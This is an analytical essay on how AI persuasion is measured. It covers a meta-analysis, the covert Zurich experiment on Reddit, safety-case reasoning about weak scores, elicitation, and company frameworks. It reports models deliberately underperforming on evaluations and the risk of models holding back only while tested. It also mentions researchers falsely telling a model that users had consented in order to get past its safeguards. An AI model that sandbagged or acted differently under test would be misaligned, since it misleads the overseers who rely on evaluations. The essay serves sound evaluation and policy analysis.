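The researchers combined different scales using Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a range of −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, this would be a lead of 0.6 points for AI, and anything from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 points ahead would fit the data. A lead of 6 points, like the one over the debaters in 2026, would be a *g* of about 0.2.

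The studies' results varied widely, and about three quarters of that variation was due to differences between the studies rather than chance. Some studies found that AI was more persuasive and others that humans were, so parity on average doesn't mean parity in each setting.

The older studies may have found no advantage for AI because they tested earlier models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and because seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations. The search for studies ended in May 2025. A model that can quickly write 294 words in reply to every objection has little advantage when each side writes only one short text. The restricted AI in the 2026 trials lost much of its advantage for a similar reason.

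Hölbling and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. In a statistical model that included the type of AI, the subject and the format together, AI did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, by about half a standard deviation. But this model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit their data too closely. Format made no significant difference when they analyzed it alone.

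None of the seven studies used o1, o3-mini or any other model from that series. The meta-analysis therefore can't confirm or refute the weak scores in OpenAI's system cards.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

In all these studies, people knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI on people who didn't know they were being studied, by posting AI-written replies on the forum ChangeMyView from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The team's draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a much more elaborate set-up than OpenAI's test with posts from the same forum.

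For each post, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B produced 16 candidate replies. Another model judged them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner about 15 minutes later. In a second version, the models also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from earlier posts. A third version used a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on successful human replies.

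| Replies from | Share that earned a delta | Rank among regular users |
|---|---|---|
| AI, post only | 16.8% | 98.7th percentile |
| AI, with the poster's details | 18.0% | 99.4th percentile |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 9.0% | 88.9th percentile |
| Human users | 2.7% | – |

None of these was a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model did about half as well as the others, which again suggests that training a model to imitate successful persuasion can be a poor way to elicit persuasive ability.

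The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the team decided not to publish its results. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee had approved the study and a researcher reviewed every comment.

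Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43%, the AI claimed a first-person identity, such as a lawyer, an immigrant or a medical worker. Almost two thirds appealed to experience. Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the researchers had also falsely told one of their models that the users had given informed consent. This was a form of elicitation, since it was meant to get past the model's safeguards.

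Munger argues that the results have little scientific value. The team discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If people were more likely to keep a post after a persuasive reply, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect.

A simple calculation suggests that the deleted posts could not explain all of the AI's advantage over people. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and users deleted posts at the same rate in every version, the success rate for AI given only the post would fall from 16.8% to 16.8 × 478 / 1,061 = 7.6%, which is still almost three times the human rate. However, its percentile could fall a long way.

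Munger's other objection is harder to answer. The human comparison group includes people who wrote a quick reply, while the AI produced 16 drafts and submitted the best. It could also invent a suitable life story, which an honest user can't do. The experiment therefore shows that a well-resourced and dishonest operation could outperform ordinary users, but not that the models argue better than a person who tries equally hard and is equally willing to lie.

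### Why the two percentiles don't match

Linch reads the results of the Zurich experiment on Reddit as evidence that OpenAI's test underelicited its models. Linch puts GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, slightly below OpenAI's reported range of 80 to 90, and at the 98th in the Zurich experiment. The set-ups give this reading some support, because the Zurich experiment chose the best of 16 replies, which probably improved the replies, and OpenAI describes nothing similar for its own test.

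The OpenAI and Zurich percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's is the chance that a single model reply is graded higher than a single human reply. The Zurich team's is the share of regular users whose average success rate was lower than the AI's. Averages vary much less than single replies, so a moderate advantage can put the AI above nearly everyone on the Zurich measure.

The same AI replies can score 57 or 100, depending on the formula. Suppose every user earns a delta for 3% of replies and the AI earns one for 17%. The Zurich method ranks the AI above all users, at the 100th percentile. OpenAI's method compares a random AI reply with a random human reply. The AI reply succeeds where the human reply fails in 16.5% of pairs (0.17 × 0.97), and both succeed or both fail in 81%. If each tie counts as half a win, the AI scores 57.

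The judges also differed. OpenAI's raters graded arguments about opinions they did not hold, while Reddit users decided whether to change their own. The Reddit users also believed they were talking with a person, who might be describing a real experience. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles, so its size is not a reliable measure of how much persuasive ability OpenAI failed to elicit. A fair comparison would have the same raters judge replies written with OpenAI's prompt and replies chosen from 16 candidates.

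### From the laboratory to real influence

Linch doubts that success in experiments carries over to the real world. Linch's best guess is that AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, including relationship-building, mass campaigns and deception. The trials point to a higher level, but Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects outside the laboratory. That apparent lack is weaker evidence than it may seem, because successful covert persuasion is hard to see. According to the Zurich team, no one on the forum said during the four months that they suspected its comments came from AI.

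Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind in conversation. Experimenters pay participants for their attention, and the typical conversation in the expert trials lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot.

A rough formula shows how much this matters:

average change = share who take part × effect of the conversation.

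An AI that is more persuasive than a human in the laboratory could still change opinion less per person contacted if fewer people talk to it. If a campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation with an AI that moves them by 13 points, average opinion across the million moves by 0.13 points. In the expert trials, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after several months, which would leave a change of about 0.02 points. A human canvasser who gets 5% of people to talk and moves them by 7 points would initially move the average by 0.35 points.

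However, the AI can contact more people for the same money. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and other researchers that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is smaller than the price of generating text would suggest, because most of the expense lies in finding people who will listen.

This limit applies mainly to campaigns that have to seek people out. Chen and colleagues worry about people who already go to an AI system for political information and would then get messages from whoever controls it. The system would already have their attention and could return to a subject in many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested people in several sessions but not over months of ordinary use, so their follow-up can't show whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from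 fading.

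## What a weak score can show about risk

xAI concluded from Grok 4.20's 8% in MakeMeSay that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk through advanced persuasion. To get from a low score to low risk, a company has to assume several things that the score itself doesn't show.

### The argument step by step

Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) drafted one for hacking by AI models. They used an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest kind and because developers already rely on it, often without spelling it out.

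The template starts from a specific danger, such as a person without technical skills who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the real attack and decide in advance what score would show that the model had raised this person to the level of a trained beginner. If the model scores lower, they still have to argue that their test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

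A persuasion version might concern a fraudster with no talent for deception who uses a model to talk pensioners out of their savings. To infer low risk from a low score, the company would need to show that:

- the test tracks the kind of persuasion the fraudster needs;
- the model tried to succeed;
- the testers drew out as much ability as a capable fraudster could afford to;
- no cheap method will raise the score after release.

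If the company gives each of the four claims an 80% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The risk may be low even if one claim is false, because a model that refused to try might also have failed if it had tried. But the score would no longer be good evidence that the risk is low. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities.

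### Whether the test tracks the harm

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest dangerous tasks, since a model that fails them is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works if the easy task is a necessary step towards the harm. For example, an attacker has to find a flaw in a program before exploiting it. But a fraudster doesn't need to win at MakeMeSay, so a model that does badly at the game could still be capable of fraud.

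A score also needs a human comparison. OpenAI compared its models' ChangeMyView replies with human ones, but gave no human scores for its two games. Deep research won 24% of MakeMeSay games, which would be worrying if practised con artists won 15% and reassuring if they won 90%.

Testers could check a cheap test by running it on ten models that have also been tested on people and comparing how the two methods rank them. The evidence so far is discouraging. In MindGames, o3 looked almost unable to persuade a program but persuaded people at least as well as humans did.

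Goemans and colleagues warn that developers may also be tempted to choose tasks that their model does badly. This is harder when developers choose tasks by starting from the possible harms. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind listed the economic, physical, psychological and societal harms that manipulation could cause, then concentrated on the high-risk areas where its experts thought severe harm was least remote. Outsiders can dispute that choice, which they couldn't do if the company named only a game and a score.

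Some harms take longer than any of these tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3-mini card that repeated interactions over weeks or months might have effects its evaluations do not capture. A romance fraudster spends months building trust, so a 15-turn game may be unable to measure the ability most useful for that crime.

### Whether the model tried

If a model scores low because it refuses, the score is evidence about a safeguard, and the risk depends on how well that safeguard works. OpenAI entered a nearly finished o3-mini in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants tried to get past the model's safeguards on subjects that included political persuasion. Their average success rate was 3.6%, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1. If every attempt had an independent 3.6% chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least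 once, so the company would have to notice and stop such a user.

Sandbagging is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues wrote their template and considered the leading models very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, summarizes tests by Apollo Research, which found that both models sometimes deliberately underperformed on evaluations when this helped their goals and they could plausibly deny it. METR, which also tested the models, saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that sandbagging might not be visible there.

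Goemans and colleagues regard sandbagging as less relevant to misuse, perhaps because a model that also holds back when a fraudster uses it would be of little use. But a model that recognises tests could hold back only during them and still help a fraudster.

### "Lower bound" and "maximum capability elicitation"

In the deep research system card, OpenAI made two claims about its persuasion results that conflict if taken literally. It wrote that the production models represent "the maximum capability elicitation" because the model does not refuse to play MakeMeSay. In the next paragraph, it wrote that the results are probably lower bounds, because more scaffolding or better elicitation could substantially raise performance.

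A model can attempt every game and still play worse after safety training, as o3-mini's MakeMeSay scores suggest. OpenAI also notes that safety measures may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in MakeMePay. So even if OpenAI only meant that the research version would do no better than the released one, that conclusion doesn't follow.

OpenAI put more effort into eliciting abilities other than persuasion. For the hacking exercises and software problems, it adjusted the research version's settings and tools by hand to improve its performance without web access. It describes nothing similar for persuasion.

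OpenAI also gave the model more chances at hacking, running each exercise 16 times and reporting the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. With web access, the released model solved about 30% of the professional-level exercises on a single attempt and 70% within 12, although it found some of the solutions online. Deep research won 24% of its MakeMeSay games. If it had the same independent chance in every game, its chance of winning at least once in 12 games with a given codeword would be 96%. If it always won with some codewords and never with others, the figure would stay at 24%. OpenAI played 32 games per codeword, so it could work out which case is closer to the truth.

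The lower-bound claim is correct, but it weakens any reassurance from a low score. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous and can't show that it is safe. Let *S* be the measured score, *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and *g* the most that further elicitation within a misuser's budget could add. The company needs to show that

S + g < T.

In its cards, OpenAI reports *S* and acknowledges that *g* may be more than zero, but doesn't estimate *g*. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI considered further elicitation "likely" to bring out more than its tests had. A month later, in the deep research card, it wrote only that this "could" happen.

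For political opinions, the UK AISI experiments give a rough idea of *g*. A better instruction added up to 5 points, while reply selection added less than 1 on average for commercial models. Suppose a company sets *T* at 12 points. A model that scores 8 with a plain instruction might pass 12 with a better one. If it still scores 8 after testers have tried several instructions and reply selection, the company has a much better case that the model can't reach 12.

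OpenAI has since adopted a stricter testing standard for other risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated seven weeks after the deep research card, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning it. Even when testers have met all these conditions, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. But these rules cover only the risks that OpenAI formally tracks, and the same update removed persuasion from that list.

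### What a misuser can afford, now and later

The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on who might misuse the model. A lone fraudster can rewrite prompts and pay for a subscription. A government or a large criminal group can also fine-tune the model and build software around it. Goemans and colleagues warn that governments may have private collections of software flaws that are better training material than anything the testers own. The equivalent for persuasion would be records of which messages got people to hand over money. A criminal call centre could have thousands of these records, which a company that tests on volunteers doesn't have.

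Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recognises this problem in general terms. It says that evaluations need to be conservative because other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk.

The same budget can also elicit more capability as techniques improve. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, so Goemans and colleagues think the safety case for an open model needs to cover improvements further into the future. They recommend that developers watch public leaderboards and developer forums for new elicitation methods, and set the danger threshold low enough to allow for them.

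OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if the company allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that undermine the earlier assessment. Smaller updates require one only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A company that didn't measure persuasion after each update couldn't detect a jump like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

### The cost and speed of deep research

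OpenAI gave another reason, unrelated to test scores, for thinking that deep research posed a limited persuasion risk. The model needed a lot of computing power, responded slowly and had low usage limits. OpenAI argued that someone running a mass campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

This argument is about how people would use the model, so it could be right even if deep research were extremely persuasive. It works best for live conversation, because few voters would wait several minutes for each reply. It works less well for text that a campaign writes once and sends to everyone. If a leaflet cost $5 to generate and reached 100,000 people, it would cost 0.005 cents per reader.

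Slowness also matters little if the target is one valuable person. A fraudster who wants a finance director to approve a false invoice can wait half an hour for a well-researched email. The fraudster could also use deep research to gather material on the director, then use a faster model for the conversation.

OpenAI could raise the usage limits at any time, and the argument would then need checking again. The argument also compares deep research with cheaper models. If those models are better suited to mass persuasion, deep research may add little risk, but they could still be dangerous.

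### Whether the worry can be refuted

A company could fairly object that critics can explain away any low score. If the model fails with one prompt, they can ask for another, and if it fails with ten, they can ask for fine-tuning. Testing would then be pointless, because a low score could never count in a model's favour.

When testers fail to elicit an ability, that is evidence the model lacks it, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed if the ability was there. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that the model can reach the danger threshold within a realistic budget. If their methods would reveal such an ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 4%. If their methods would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 23%. Testers can use password-locked models to estimate this detection rate.

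A stopping rule can make the dispute more concrete. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers keep revising prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding until they no longer see spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement.

Suppose a model moves opinion by 8 points with the plain instruction, 10.3 with the best of several instructions, 10.9 when reply selection is added, and 11 when fine-tuning is added too. The successive gains are 2.3, 0.6 and 0.1 points. If the company had set the danger threshold at 15 points before it started, it could reasonably stop trying to raise the score. The margin would be too small to justify stopping if the threshold were 11.5, even though the gains had levelled off.

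Small studies can make gains appear to level off when they haven't. A study like UK AISI's, with 750 people per group, would miss most 1-point gains and would need about 3,800 per group to detect them reliably. Testers should report the largest further gain that their data can't rule out, and check that a gain of that size would leave the model below the threshold.

Gains can also level off for one method while another still works. In MindGames, a hint barely helped o1-preview, but a forced choice did help. A good stopping rule would therefore require trying several kinds of method, and might let an outside reviewer choose one of them.

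Once testers have met such a rule, a critic who still suspects a hidden ability should have to name an affordable method and predict how much it will add. Testers can then check the prediction. These checks can refute the worry for a particular kind of misuser and the methods known at the time, though not for every possible budget.

### What a persuasion report should disclose

Readers can judge this argument only if they know what the testers did. Goemans and colleagues want developers to document how they elicited a model's abilities and to give independent reviewers that record, with transcripts of individual runs. The table applies this recommendation to persuasion and compares it with the persuasion section of OpenAI's deep research card.

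| What to disclose | Why it matters | Deep research card |
|---|---|---|
| The harm in question and the score that would signal danger | Readers need to know what counts as low | A general description of the risk; mentions the 95th percentile for ChangeMyView but gives no such mark for the games |
| Human scores on the same test | They give the model's score a meaning | ChangeMyView only |
| The model version and its settings | Others can repeat the test | Released version, without web access in the games; no reasoning setting |
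| The share of tasks attempted, including half-hearted attempts | It separates unwillingness from inability | States that the model does not refuse |
| Every elicitation method and its effect | Readers can see whether the gains levelled off | None specific to persuasion |
| The number of trials and of different tasks | Readers can judge the role of chance | 1,000 MakeMePay conversations and 32 games per codeword, but not the number of codewords |
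| Outside review | It guards against convenient choices | None described for persuasion |

Most of this would be easy to publish because the testers already have it. But a detailed account of the most manipulative prompts would help fraudsters, so a company could publish how much each elicitation method raised the score and show the prompts only to reviewers.

### How current rules treat persuasion

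OpenAI's framework no longer requires any such report. The April 2025 version covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. To track a risk formally, OpenAI also requires that the harm be plausible, measurable, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion does not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it fails.

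OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards that show where content came from. This argument has some merit, because content labels and fraud controls can work whichever model a criminal uses, but they don't measure how persuasive the next model will be.

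Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, OpenAI's label for dangers that need more study before it can track them. One of those categories, long-range autonomy, does include social engineering as part of longer operations such as cyberattacks. So OpenAI still has a reason to study how well a model deceives people, although political persuasion and ordinary fraud would mostly fall outside that category.

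The framework may change again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. Astra's possible critical rating for hacking and an unreleased model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face prompted the rewrite, and neither concerned persuasion. OpenAI was still using its existing framework to rate Astra in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

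Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under version 3.1, from April 2026, a model reaches the exploratory danger level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition covers change "over the course of interactions with the model", so it could include the slow build-up of trust that short tests miss.

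Google sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches the danger level. It says it tries to test models with appropriate scaffolding and computing power. In its study of manipulation, Google DeepMind compared a model that researchers explicitly steered, one they steered less explicitly and a baseline without AI. Comparing the results of the two sets of instructions gives some evidence of how much the prompt matters.

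The Gemini 3 Pro report from November 2025 concludes that the model was more effective at manipulation than the baseline without generative AI but did not reach the alert thresholds. Google's estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain over earlier models.

Google's framework counts a model as an acceptable risk if it hasn't reached any of the framework's danger levels, because such a model shouldn't have the necessary capabilities. This is an inability argument, so it depends on how good the elicitation was. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

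The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the evidence described above. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess. Signatories must also guard against underelicitation and sandbagging, and match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's policy might contain, with separate sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, rigorous tests and independent assessors.

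Signatories report their results to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. So a company that publishes no persuasion score may still have tested for persuasion. The code also lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could measure the same effect and reach opposite decisions about release.
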